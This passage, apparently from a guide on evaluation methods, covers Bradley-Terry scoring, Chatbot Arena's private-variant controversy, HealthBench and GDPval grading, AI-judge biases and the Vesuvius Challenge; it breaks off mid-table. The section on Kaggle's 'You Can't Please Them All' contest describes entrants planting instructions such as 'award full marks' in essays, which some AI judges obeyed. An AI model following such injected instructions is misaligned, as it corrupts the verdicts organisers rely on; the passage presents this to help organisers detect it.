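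### From pairwise choices to a score

The simplest score for pairwise choices is the share of comparisons an entry wins, but this is unfair if some entries meet stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, allows for the opponent. It gives each entry $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

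The second form uses the Elo scale from chess, where $R_i$ is $400/\ln 10$ (about 174) times $\beta_i$ plus any constant. An entry that leads another by 100 points should win with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%.

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. It maximises $\sum w_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ beats } j)$, where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A never meets C. If B's score is set at 1,000, A gets 1,100 and C gets 900. The model predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

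*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out assumptions behind that prediction. The comparisons must be a fair sample, and a chain of comparisons must link all the entries. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If judges actually preferred C to A 64% of the time in the example above, all three entries would get the same score.

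The number of comparisons limits how precise the score can be. For an entry compared $n$ times with evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 11 points after 1,000 comparisons and about 6 after 3,000.

### The Loebner Prize and evasive answers

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest first held in 1991, was an early lesson in what judges reward. Its judges exchanged typed messages with hidden partners and tried to tell the programs from the people. The prize went to the program that seemed most human to them.

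In the first Loebner Prize contest, judges talked with people and programs that each kept to one topic. Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and half of the ten judges took it for a person. The topic was a clever choice because someone who is joking can ignore a question or change the subject, so a program that didn't understand a question could do the same without arousing suspicion. Several judges mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

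Eugene Goostman, a program that came second in later contests, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The persona provided an excuse for its bad English and gaps in knowledge.

These programs did what the rules required. The judges had to decide who seemed human, and an evasive person still seems human. If the organisers wanted programs that understood what people said, they could also have asked judges to record whether each reply answered the question. A joke that evaded the question might then have earned a point for seeming human but none for understanding.

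### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has let anyone judge AI models since 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site scores the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Visitors bring new requests every day, so a company can't simply train its model to memorise the test.

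A company can, however, adapt a model to the voters' taste. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta tested on the Arena differed from the one people could download. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later that month Singh and colleagues published an audit of 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company could see each variant's score and publish only the score of the model it chose to release. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

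Publishing only the best of several variants can raise a score through luck. If 27 identical copies of a model each collect 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high on average. Arena estimated this effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as new votes come in.

The other is that the variants really differ in how much voters like them, and the company picks the favourite. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they give the gain as about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. The operators replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. They also argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

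I think the operators are right about luck, provided enough fresh votes arrive. Their second argument holds only if the model voters like best is also the best model, and the Llama 4 episode gives some reason to doubt that. Willison complained that the operators' first response skipped this point. Selective publication gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking, and it makes comparisons between them unfair, because a company that tries 27 variants can overtake a company that has generally better models but tries only one.

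Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but four other models ranked between the two copies, so a gap in rank of that size is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Yang and Chen found a similar problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses automatic tests instead of votes (*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, 2026). They checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to support the claim, even if nobody had tested private variants. They also note that variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so under their example assumptions, 27 variants offer as much scope for luck as 5 to 19 independent attempts.

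Singh and colleagues also complained that the Arena's data was shared unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received less than a third between them. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with real voters.

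### What the Arena changed

The table compares the audit's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Recommendation | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: companies see these results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for instance to three at a time | Not adopted: companies may test several if the system has room |
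| Retire proprietary and open models in equal shares | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted: each public model usually has an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

The fourth row is still a change, because under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in September, higher-scoring models appeared more often. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

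Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" mark after its release until enough new votes arrive. It also records that the operators began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. These changes address luck and some kinds of manipulation, but they don't stop a company from testing many variants and releasing the one that voters like best.

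In June 2026 the operators added a ranking for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It uses votes as well as users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file. Behavioural measures need checking too. One counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The operators changed this measure in September.

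### Correcting votes for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or has neat headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt by the Arena's founders to separate this effect from the content. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma x)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the difference in style between the two answers, such as a difference in length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to it. The program estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together from the votes.

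Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points. In the formula, $\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma x$ is then 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, 0.11 remains, and A's lead shrinks to about 18 points. When LMSYS corrected its actual ranking for length and formatting, the order changed.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the operators later added emojis and emotional tone to the correction. In May 2026 they corrected for two more biases in votes from one kind of session. Voters had favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had given the earlier answers in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time.

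The best evidence for style correction comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with a fixed baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that estimating what the judge would prefer if both answers were the same length raised the test's correlation with the Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, and made it harder to improve a score with wordy answers. But the Arena's voters have their own style preferences, so agreement with them is only partial evidence of quality.

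Style correction can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains a warning that the shorter one left out, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether voters preferred the warning or the length. Arena acknowledges that unmeasured links between tone and quality may distort its corrections.

### HealthBench: marking against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores AI models' replies to health questions. Physicians wrote the criteria for the replies, and each criterion carries positive or negative points. A grader, usually another AI model, decides whether the reply meets each one. If $m_i$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the number of points,

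$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}.$$

Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, 3 for plain language and −8 for suggesting a dangerous dose of a drug. A reply with the ambulance advice, plain language and the dangerous dose scores 5 out of a possible 18, or 28%. Without the dangerous dose, it would score 72%. When the organisers set the points, they make a medical judgement about how harshly to penalise the dangerous dose.

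To test the grader, physicians marked some of the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each case being one reply checked against one criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. That puts kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at roughly 0.36.

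The AI grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. This is the average of two F-scores, one for finding criteria that a reply met and one for finding those it didn't. A grader that always answered "met" would match the physicians' verdicts 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. Physicians' agreement with the grader ranged from 55% to 75%, as did their agreement with each other.

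Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing unusually strict or lenient judges would hardly improve agreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

Missing context and ambiguous wording in the health question more than doubled the odds that judges disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Organisers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving judges fuller cases, but only modestly, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

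### GDPval: an hour for each comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work that professionals are paid for, such as writing a legal memo or a budget. Experts from each of 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the 2025 models, at 47.6%.

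Each comparison took more than an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three outputs per task and three graders per output, scoring one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year for one person. OpenAI therefore trained a version of GPT-5 to act as a grader.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if it preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts $H$ and $A$ on the same work, agreement is the average of $1 - |H - A|$. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the machine grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. A grader that always declared a tie would get at least 50%, and the machine grader covered about three quarters of the distance from 50% to the experts' figure.

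Blinding was imperfect because the text could hint at which model wrote it. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The organisers removed names from the files but didn't edit the text, since that would have changed the work they were judging.

The win rate also combines different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting more carefully raised its win rate by 5 points. A client would care about both, but an organiser who mainly wants correct calculations should have experts record accuracy separately.

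### What AI judges prefer

AI judges are fast and cheap, but they share many of the voters' weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or following instructions. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports experiments in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

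An AI judge may also favour text like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the more capable OpenAI models. This could be partly because good work is harder to tell apart, but agreement held up better for other companies' models, so a bias towards its own style probably contributed.

The order in which answers are shown can also affect the verdict. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and judges the rest fairly. If two answers are equally good, the one always shown first will win 60% of the time, which looks like a lead of 70 Elo points. Showing every pair in both orders, and counting a tie if the verdict changes, corrects for this. It doubles the number of comparisons, but that is seldom a serious obstacle with an AI judge.

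Kaggle's 2024–25 contest *LLMs: You Can't Please Them All* was about the faults of AI judges. Entrants had to write short essays on given topics that a panel of language models would mark very differently. The score also required each judge's marks to vary from essay to essay, so entrants couldn't just rely on one generous judge and one strict one. It penalised essays that weren't in English or that resembled one another.

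The contest rewarded disagreement among the judges. With three judges and marks from 0 to 9, the ideal was for each essay to get two nines and a zero, with a different judge giving the zero each time. Entrants could try to achieve this with controversial opinions or an unusual style, but many instead put instructions to the judges in their essays, such as to award full marks. Some models followed the instructions and others didn't, so their marks differed.

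In an ordinary contest, the same trick could raise an entry's score. Organisers who use AI judges should therefore include a control entry that contains such an instruction and little else. If the control entry scores well, they need to change the judge or how it receives entries before the contest opens.

### Ways to limit the damage

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. A majority vote does not remove a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring long answers.

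In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges from different companies assessed work on GDPval tasks, and any two of them agreed 72% to 77% of the time. If two judges choosing between two options were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree only 58% of the time. The three judges may therefore be considerably more accurate than 70%, or they may share some of their mistakes. We can't tell which from their agreement alone. *Joules-to-GDP* also compares the judges with human reviewers.

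Judges can also score each quality separately. *Style Over Substance* reports that this made AI judges significantly better at taking factual accuracy into account but made no significant difference to judgements by the public. An organiser who relies on public votes needs another way to check facts.

Organisers can give the rubric to the judges but not to the system under test, as *Joules-to-GDP* did. If entrants know that a rubric gives five points for asking when the pain began, they can add that question to every reply. The case for hiding the criteria rests more on this reasoning than on measurements. Entrants still need to know what the organisers value, so a sensible compromise is to publish the general headings and a few examples but keep the individual criteria secret.

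The most direct check is to have experts judge a random sample of the outputs. Let $g_i$ be the machine's verdict on output $i$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and $h_i$ an expert's. With $N$ outputs in all and $n$ in the expert sample, the organisers can correct the machine's average by the average difference in the sample:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - g_i).$$

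Suppose the machine picks an entry as the winner in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. In a sample of 100, the machine picks it 61 times and the experts pick it 52 times. The machine's rate in the sample is 9 percentage points higher than the experts', so the corrected score is 60 − 9, or 51%.

The machine's verdicts are more useful the more often they match the experts'. If the two disagree on 35 of the 100 comparisons, which is close to the rate in GDPval, the corrected score has a standard error of about 6 points. The experts' verdicts alone would have a standard error of 5, so the organisers could leave out the machine's verdicts without losing precision. If the two disagree on only 11 comparisons, the standard error of the corrected score falls to about 3 points. In this simple form, the correction is worthwhile only when they disagree on fewer than about a quarter of the comparisons.

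The AI judge's bias may also differ between entries, as it did with OpenAI's own models in GDPval. The organisers should therefore have experts judge a separate sample of comparisons for each entry that could win. At an hour per comparison, 100 comparisons for each of five finalists would take 500 hours.

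## Contests for discovery and insight: thresholds, panels and the case against a score

Judges can compare two hospital leaflets because they know what a leaflet is for. When a contest asks for something nobody has found before, the organisers can't describe a good entry in as much detail. One solution is a threshold prize, in which the organisers announce in advance what evidence will count as success, experts check each claim against that standard, and the first team to meet it wins. Each entry either passes or fails, so nobody has to decide how much a partial discovery is worth.

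The experts must be able to recognise success without already knowing the answer. Nobody knows what an unopened scroll says, but a scholar of ancient Greek can tell whether an image shows Greek writing.

### Reading scrolls that nobody can open

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon. Hundreds survive, but opening them damages them severely. In March 2023 the entrepreneurs Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Brent Seales launched the Vesuvius Challenge. They released 3D X-ray scans of scrolls and offered more than $1 million in prizes. Reading a scroll requires tracing the crumpled layers of papyrus through the scan, flattening them, and finding ink that hardly shows up in X-rays.

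The easier threshold, for the First Letters Prize, was 10 letters within an area of 4 cm². The grand prize of $700,000 asked for much more. Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* lists the conditions:

- The entry contains at least four passages from inside the scrolls, each with at least 140 characters in a row.
- At most 15% of the characters in each passage are missing or illegible, which leaves at least 119 legible ones.
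- The text is genuine and linguistically plausible.
- The organisers can reproduce the result from the team's code and instructions.

A character counted as legible only if a reader could identify it on its own, "without papyrological interpolation". Papyrologists, who study such texts, routinely use their knowledge of Greek to fill gaps, as an English reader does with "th_ c_t s_t on the mat". If the organisers had allowed this, the count would have depended on the reader's knowledge of Greek as well as the image.

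When the organisers set these conditions, nobody had found a single letter inside a scroll, and most of them thought the chance of success within the year was below 30%.

### Safeguards against invented text

A network that has learned what Greek letters look like may draw one where the scan contains only noise. The organisers couldn't open the scroll to check, so they tried to make such mistakes unlikely and easy to spot.

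The organisers strongly discouraged programs that looked at more than 0.5 by 0.5 mm of papyrus at a time, or 64 by 64 pixels in a typical scan. A program within that limit has to classify each tiny patch as ink or not without using the rest of the letter, so letters appear only when many of these results are combined. Teams also had to generate their images directly from the scan, with no hand-drawn marks, and explain how they had guarded against invented text. A technical panel then reran the code and could also test the method on parts of the scrolls that the organisers had held back.

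Under the rules, papyrologists would see an entry only after it had passed this review, but in practice they sometimes saw images before the review was complete. Their judgement is strong evidence if the program has learned no Greek. Eight letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 24 can form about 110 billion sequences. Even if a million of these were acceptable Greek, a random sequence would pass about once in 110,000 tries. False readings are more likely to pass than this suggests, because contestants search a large area and experts may read a smudge as the letter they expect. If the program had learned Greek words as well as the appearance of ink, plausible text would be very weak evidence.

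Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) describes how the panel judged the first letters. Casey Handmer, a contestant, stared at the scans for hours and noticed a cracked texture that looked like ink. Luke Farritor trained a program on this texture. Working independently, the papyrologists all marked the same 13 letters in his image and rated their confidence in each as over 80%, 50–80% or under 50%. They read the word "porphyras", which means purple and is rare in ancient texts. One of them noted that it could be a noun or an adjective and the last letter might belong to the next word.

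Youssef Nader then found the same word with a different method and produced a clearer image. He had seen Farritor's early results and chose the same area because of them, although the announcement calls his discovery independent. He also marked what looked like letters in his program's output and trained new versions on those marks, which could reinforce an imaginary letter as well as a real one. His result still supports Farritor's, because he had first trained his program on detached fragments with visible ink rather than on the cracked texture.

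### How the grand prize became a ranking

Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger entered the grand prize together. The papyrologists reviewed 15 columns of text in anonymised entries, and each, working alone, recovered more text from this team's images than from any other team's. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reports that the entry met the threshold and contained another 11 columns, with more than 2,000 characters in all. The entry covered about 5% of one scroll, a previously unknown work about pleasure, probably by the philosopher Philodemus.

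Other teams' images showed very similar letters in the same area. That is further evidence that the letters are real, although the teams could build on one another's published code.

Under the rules, the first team to qualify would win, and the next two would get $100,000 and $50,000. Several entries arrived minutes before the deadline, and the announcement describes the winner as the most readable entry, not the earliest. The papyrologists' scores for the next three entries were tied, so the organisers split the $150,000 equally among those teams. Organisers of a threshold prize may therefore still need to rank entries, and they should decide beforehand how to do it.

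### What a single large prize would have missed

A grand prize alone would have given contestants good reason to keep partial results to themselves, so every two months or so the organisers also awarded smaller prizes, often $1,000 to $10,000, to people who published their code or research. Handmer received $10,000 for finding the ink texture. A scoring rule for that discovery would have been hard to write in advance because nobody knew the texture existed.

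The organisers hired a team to trace the layers of papyrus instead of offering a prize for it. They couldn't judge the quality of a traced layer until somebody had detected ink on it, and paying by area would have encouraged careless work.

The organizers did use an ordinary prediction contest for one part of the problem. On Kaggle, hundreds of teams competed for $100,000 to detect ink on detached fragments, for which photographs supplied the ground truth. The best programs did very well on the fragments, but none seemed to work on the scrolls until Nader adapted one.

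Later thresholds were harder to set. Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* (2024) announced a $100,000 prize for reading 90% of each of four scrolls. If the scrolls were equally long, that would be about 72 times as much text as the previous winners had read. Vesuvius Challenge's list of awards shows no winner for this prize. Another prize, for reproducing the 2023 result faster with automated tracing, drew two entries that missed the full criteria. The organisers still gave each $30,000 (Vesuvius Challenge, *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024*). Such discretion rewards good work that a badly set threshold would exclude, but it is unfair to teams that gave up because they believed the published criteria.

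Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* sets out the rules for the next grand prize, with a deadline in June 2027:

| | 2023 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First prize | $700,000 | $800,000 |
| Text required | Four passages of 140 characters | Nearly the whole written surface of one scroll |
| Legible characters | 85% of each passage | 70% of the preserved characters in each counted column |
| Area the program sees at once | More than 0.5 by 0.5 mm strongly discouraged | Any size, if the team shows that the letters are real |
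| Test on known answers | Not required of teams | Teams must report results on data with known ink |
| Training data | No rule about overlap | None from the regions the program reads |
| Human work in tracing the layers | No fixed limit | Up to eight documented hours |

The ban on overlap stops a program from memorising hand-marked letters and then appearing to discover them. The tie-breaking rules are still unclear. Under one provision the first qualifying team wins, but under another the organisers rank entries under review at the same time by number of legible lines.

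The First Letters Prize now offers $50,000 for each scroll in which nobody has read anything yet. Contestants must mark the rows of text in their images, over a picture of the papyrus fibres where possible. Writing usually runs parallel to the horizontal fibres, so letters at odd angles are suspect even if they seem to spell words. The organisers awarded two of these prizes in October 2026 and three more in November, one of them for an image that includes the phrase "of this man". These awards brought the total prize money awarded since 2023 to $2,199,250.

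### Contests that ask for an insight

The Vesuvius organisers knew what form a success would take, though not what the text said. In an analytics contest, the organisers supply data and a general goal, and entrants decide what is worth reporting. For example, Kaggle hosted a contest for the National Football League (NFL) on making punt plays in American football safer. Ranking proposals by predicted injuries would have favoured a team that proposed abolishing the punt. Nobody could know a proposal's real effect until the league tried it, so judges had to assess the reasoning with a rubric.

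The format required manual scoring and drew fewer entrants, but Escalante and colleagues think it produced insights that a single-metric contest would have missed. However, judges who score with a rubric often disagree, as the physicians did in HealthBench.

The VAST Challenge, a contest in visual analytics (the use of interactive graphics to make sense of data), has tried to test for insight using problems with a known answer. In its early years, from 2006, the organisers invented a plot and hid it among fictional news reports and other records. Teams described the plot, gave their evidence, and explained how their software had helped them find it. The organisers could check these descriptions against the planted plot. But a patient team could find the plot by reading every document, so a correct answer was little evidence that the software was useful. Judges, including professional analysts,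 therefore also assessed how teams had reached their answers.

Researchers at Virginia Tech tried to measure insight more directly. They asked people to think aloud while exploring a dataset, counted each person's distinct observations, and had an expert rate the value of each one. The results depend on how one combines the ratings. Someone who makes twelve trivial observations worth 1 point each gets a higher total than someone who makes two important ones worth 5 each. Averaging the ratings reverses the order, but it also penalises people for mentioning minor observations along with major ones.

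Data analysis challenges didn't always need a score. Donoho collected data on about 400 cars for one at a 1983 statistics conference. At the time, he recalls, a contestant could even aim to change people's ideas of what could be done with a dataset. He calls this view "humanistic" and says the move to fixed metrics surprised him. His car data later became a standard exercise in predicting fuel consumption, in which students get a clear score for their predictions but no credit for noticing anything else about the cars.

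### When measured outcomes are enough

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, object to relying on scores even for some prediction tasks. They distinguish two ways of judging an algorithm. With outcome reasoning, people look only at how well its outputs match what happened. With model reasoning, people examine how it links inputs to outputs, checking whether its errors fit its assumptions and whether what it has learned agrees with what they know, for instance that taller people tend to weigh more. They can do this before anyone uses the algorithm.

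A challenge relies on outcome reasoning. A properly run challenge justifies the claim that algorithm A did better than algorithm B on the contest's data. Rodu and Baiocchi argue that this result gives no sound basis for predicting how A will do on data nobody has yet, especially if nobody understands how A works.

Outcome reasoning works well inside a challenge because a script measures every error, teams can correct their programs and try again, mistakes cost little, and nobody has to agree with how a program works. Rodu and Baiocchi turn these features into four conditions for relying on outcomes in real use:

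| Condition | What must be true in use | A problem that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | People can compare the predictions with what happens | A program that replaces a patient's diagnosis, so nobody learns the correct one |
| Adaptability | They can correct the algorithm soon enough for it to matter | A US presidential election, because voters' priorities may change before the next one |
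| Resilience | They can bear the cost of the errors | Investing a family's savings, if the family can't absorb losses as a large trading firm can |
| Agnosis | They can accept an algorithm that conflicts with their beliefs | A prison sentence, because the defendant is owed a reason |

If a problem fails any one of these conditions, people should ask for model reasoning before they use the algorithm. Whether a problem meets them depends on whom one asks. An administrator who sees the outcomes of thousands of patients may find that a program for sorting mild symptoms meets all four. For a single patient, the program makes one prediction, and a later correction comes too late. Recommending products to shoppers generally meets all four, since the shop sees what people buy and a bad suggestion does little harm.

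Their longest example is an imaginary court that wants to predict which defendants will reoffend. It holds a contest, and several hundred companies bid. Company A wins with an algorithm too complex for anyone to understand. Company B does noticeably worse with a secret algorithm. Company C comes third with a linear regression, a simple weighted sum of facts about the defendant, which it is willing to publish.

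The court chooses A, and Rodu and Baiocchi think it should probably have disqualified A. If the court jails everyone above a certain risk score, nobody can find out whether those people would have reoffended, so the problem fails on measurement. A recession could change the pattern of crime before anyone retrains the algorithm. Public defenders and prisoners' advocates are unlikely to tolerate wrongful imprisonment or unexplained sentences. B's staff may understand their algorithm, but everyone else has to trust them, and only C offers an argument that other people can examine.

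Rodu and Baiocchi accept that the conditions can hold to a degree. The Pew Research Center wanted to know which of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress discussed sexual assault. Its researchers labelled about 500 by hand, trained a program to label the rest, and checked a few of its answers. Strictly, this fails the measurement condition. But mistakes would have done little harm, so a few checks were enough. If the study could have redirected millions of dollars of funding, the researchers would have needed to check many more posts.

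Organisers can sometimes fix a failed condition. If a website always shows each visitor the advert its algorithm ranks highest, its operators can't tell how that visitor would have responded to the others. Giving every advert some chance of appearing lets them estimate each one's average effect on similar visitors.

### The case for contests

Rodu and Baiocchi prefer outcome reasoning wherever the four conditions hold, because it produces the best predictions. They compare model reasoning to barter, in which people must work out the value of every pair of goods separately, and outcome reasoning to money, because a single score lets people compare very different algorithms quickly.

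Model reasoning also has weaknesses that a contest can expose. A regression may match everyone's beliefs and still predict badly, and if those beliefs are wrong, the match doesn't count in its favor. Company C should lose the contract if its understandable formula is barely better than chance on held-out cases. The court could use a contest to eliminate weak entries, then choose among the rest by examining how they work. Rodu and Baiocchi accept that a contest may be a good way to narrow the choices, depending on what the people affected think of the four conditions.

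The Vesuvius Challenge goes further, because its organisers made model reasoning part of the contest. Its problem fails measurement, since people can't open the scroll to check what an ink-detection program finds. The Kaggle programs showed that a high score on fragments would not have been enough, so the organisers studied the code, limited what the programs could see for a reason anyone can follow, and asked papyrologists whether the result made sense. Rodu and Baiocchi's argument therefore counts against trusting a leaderboard on its own, but not against holding a contest.

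Contests can also be fast. The Vesuvius contestants went from no letters to 15 columns in less than a year. But they built on two decades of work by Seales and his team, and the organisers believe that removing any one of many contributions would have prevented success in that time. Nobody knows how quickly a conventional research project with the same money would have read the scroll.

### Insight and deployment challenges

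In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Mendrik and Aylward (2018) offer a way to decide how much one can conclude from a contest's result. In that paper they first separated insight challenges, which are meant to find promising approaches, from deployment challenges, which are meant to find a working solution.

Mendrik and Aylward want organisers of deployment challenges to test whether an entry is good enough to use, which amounts to setting a threshold. Coming first isn't enough, because a program that outlines tumours slightly better than its rivals may win by a statistically significant margin without letting doctors spare any more healthy tissue from radiation.

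In an insight challenge, the organisers learn most from analysing the entries after the contest. They might, for example, look for methods that the top quarter share. Mendrik and Aylward are less concerned here about teams climbing the leaderboard by making small adjustments to fit the test data, because small gains don't matter in such a contest. That seems too relaxed. If the leading entries rank highly because they fit the test data, the methods they share may simply be the ones that fit it best, and the organisers would draw the wrong lesson.

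The distinction is useful because organisers can easily confuse the two kinds of challenge. The Kaggle contest on fragments had good ground truth and a clear score, but as a test of reading scrolls it was only an insight challenge. Anyone who treated it as a deployment challenge would have declared the problem solved too early.

Mendrik and Aylward are more confident than Rodu and Baiocchi that a contest with a large, representative sample can show that a problem is solved. Their confidence is reasonable while the cases stay the same. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the old sample no longer represents its patients, and the hospital has to keep checking some of the program's outputs.

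A larger sample doesn't help much if it comes with worse labels. In a simulation by Mendrik and Aylward, 200 correctly labelled cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two programs. With 2% of the cases mislabelled, it took about 500.

Even a good sample doesn't explain why the winner won. Escalante and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Frank Hutter, who complains that among skilled teams, the one with the most people and engineering effort often wins. He proposes splitting the task into parts and holding a separate contest for each, with everything else fixed. One contest might compare ways of preparing the data, and another training methods.

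However, the parts may interfere with each other. For example, a standard program might be right 80% of the time. A new training method might raise this to 83%, and a new way of preparing the data might raise it to 85%, so each would win its own contest, but the two together might reach only 82%. Hutter suggests running the contests in parallel and inserting the best parts from each into the others, which would reveal the conflict before anyone relied on the combination.

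## Combining several measures into one ranking

Even a contest on a single task can have a target with several parts. A hospital that wants software to transcribe doctors' dictation needs it to get ordinary words right, get drug names right and cope with background noise. The organisers can measure each of these separately, but to name a winner they need a rule for combining the measurements. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of words a program transcribed correctly:

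| Program | Ordinary words | Drug names | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 25 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 66 |
| C | 80 | 62 | 60 |

The organisers have at least six options, and each of the three programs wins under at least one of them:

| Rule | What the organisers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add (here with equal weights) | A wins with an average of 70.0, against 68.7 for B and 67.3 for C |
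| Product | Multiply the scores as fractions | B wins with 0.32, against 0.30 for C and 0.21 for A |
| Average rank | Rank the programs on each measure and average the ranks | A wins with 1.67, against 2.00 for B and 2.33 for C |
| Minimum thresholds and one ranked measure | Require 60% on drug names and noisy recordings, then rank by ordinary words | C wins, because A fails a threshold |
| Separate tracks | Name a winner for each measure | A wins two tracks and B wins one |
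| Published profile | Publish the first table | Nobody wins |

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a program can lose 30 points on noisy recordings and make up for it by gaining 30 points on drug names. Multiplying the scores instead rewards proportional gains, so raising a score from 25 to 50 doubles the overall score, as does raising one from 45 to 90. This makes a serious weakness hard to offset with gains elsewhere, and a program that scores zero on any measure scores zero overall.

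A measure's influence on a weighted sum also depends on how widely its scores vary. If every program gets between 94% and 96% of ordinary words right but between 20% and 80% of the words in noisy recordings, equal weights leave ordinary words with almost no influence on the ranking. One remedy is to convert each score $x$ to a z-score, $z = (x - \bar{x})/s$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the entries on that measure and $s$ is their standard deviation. Every measure then has the same spread. But a difference of two points in ordinary words may count as much as a difference of 60 points in noise, and a program's score depends on which other programs were entered.

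Thresholds suit requirements that an entry must meet to be of any use. But a 60% threshold fails an entry that scores 59% and passes one that scores 60%, and it gives teams no reason to improve their score once they have passed.

### One pair of systems and three kinds of average

Even when all the measurements are in seconds, the choice of average can reverse a result. Here two systems each perform two tasks:

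| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 100 s | 101 s | 10.0 s |
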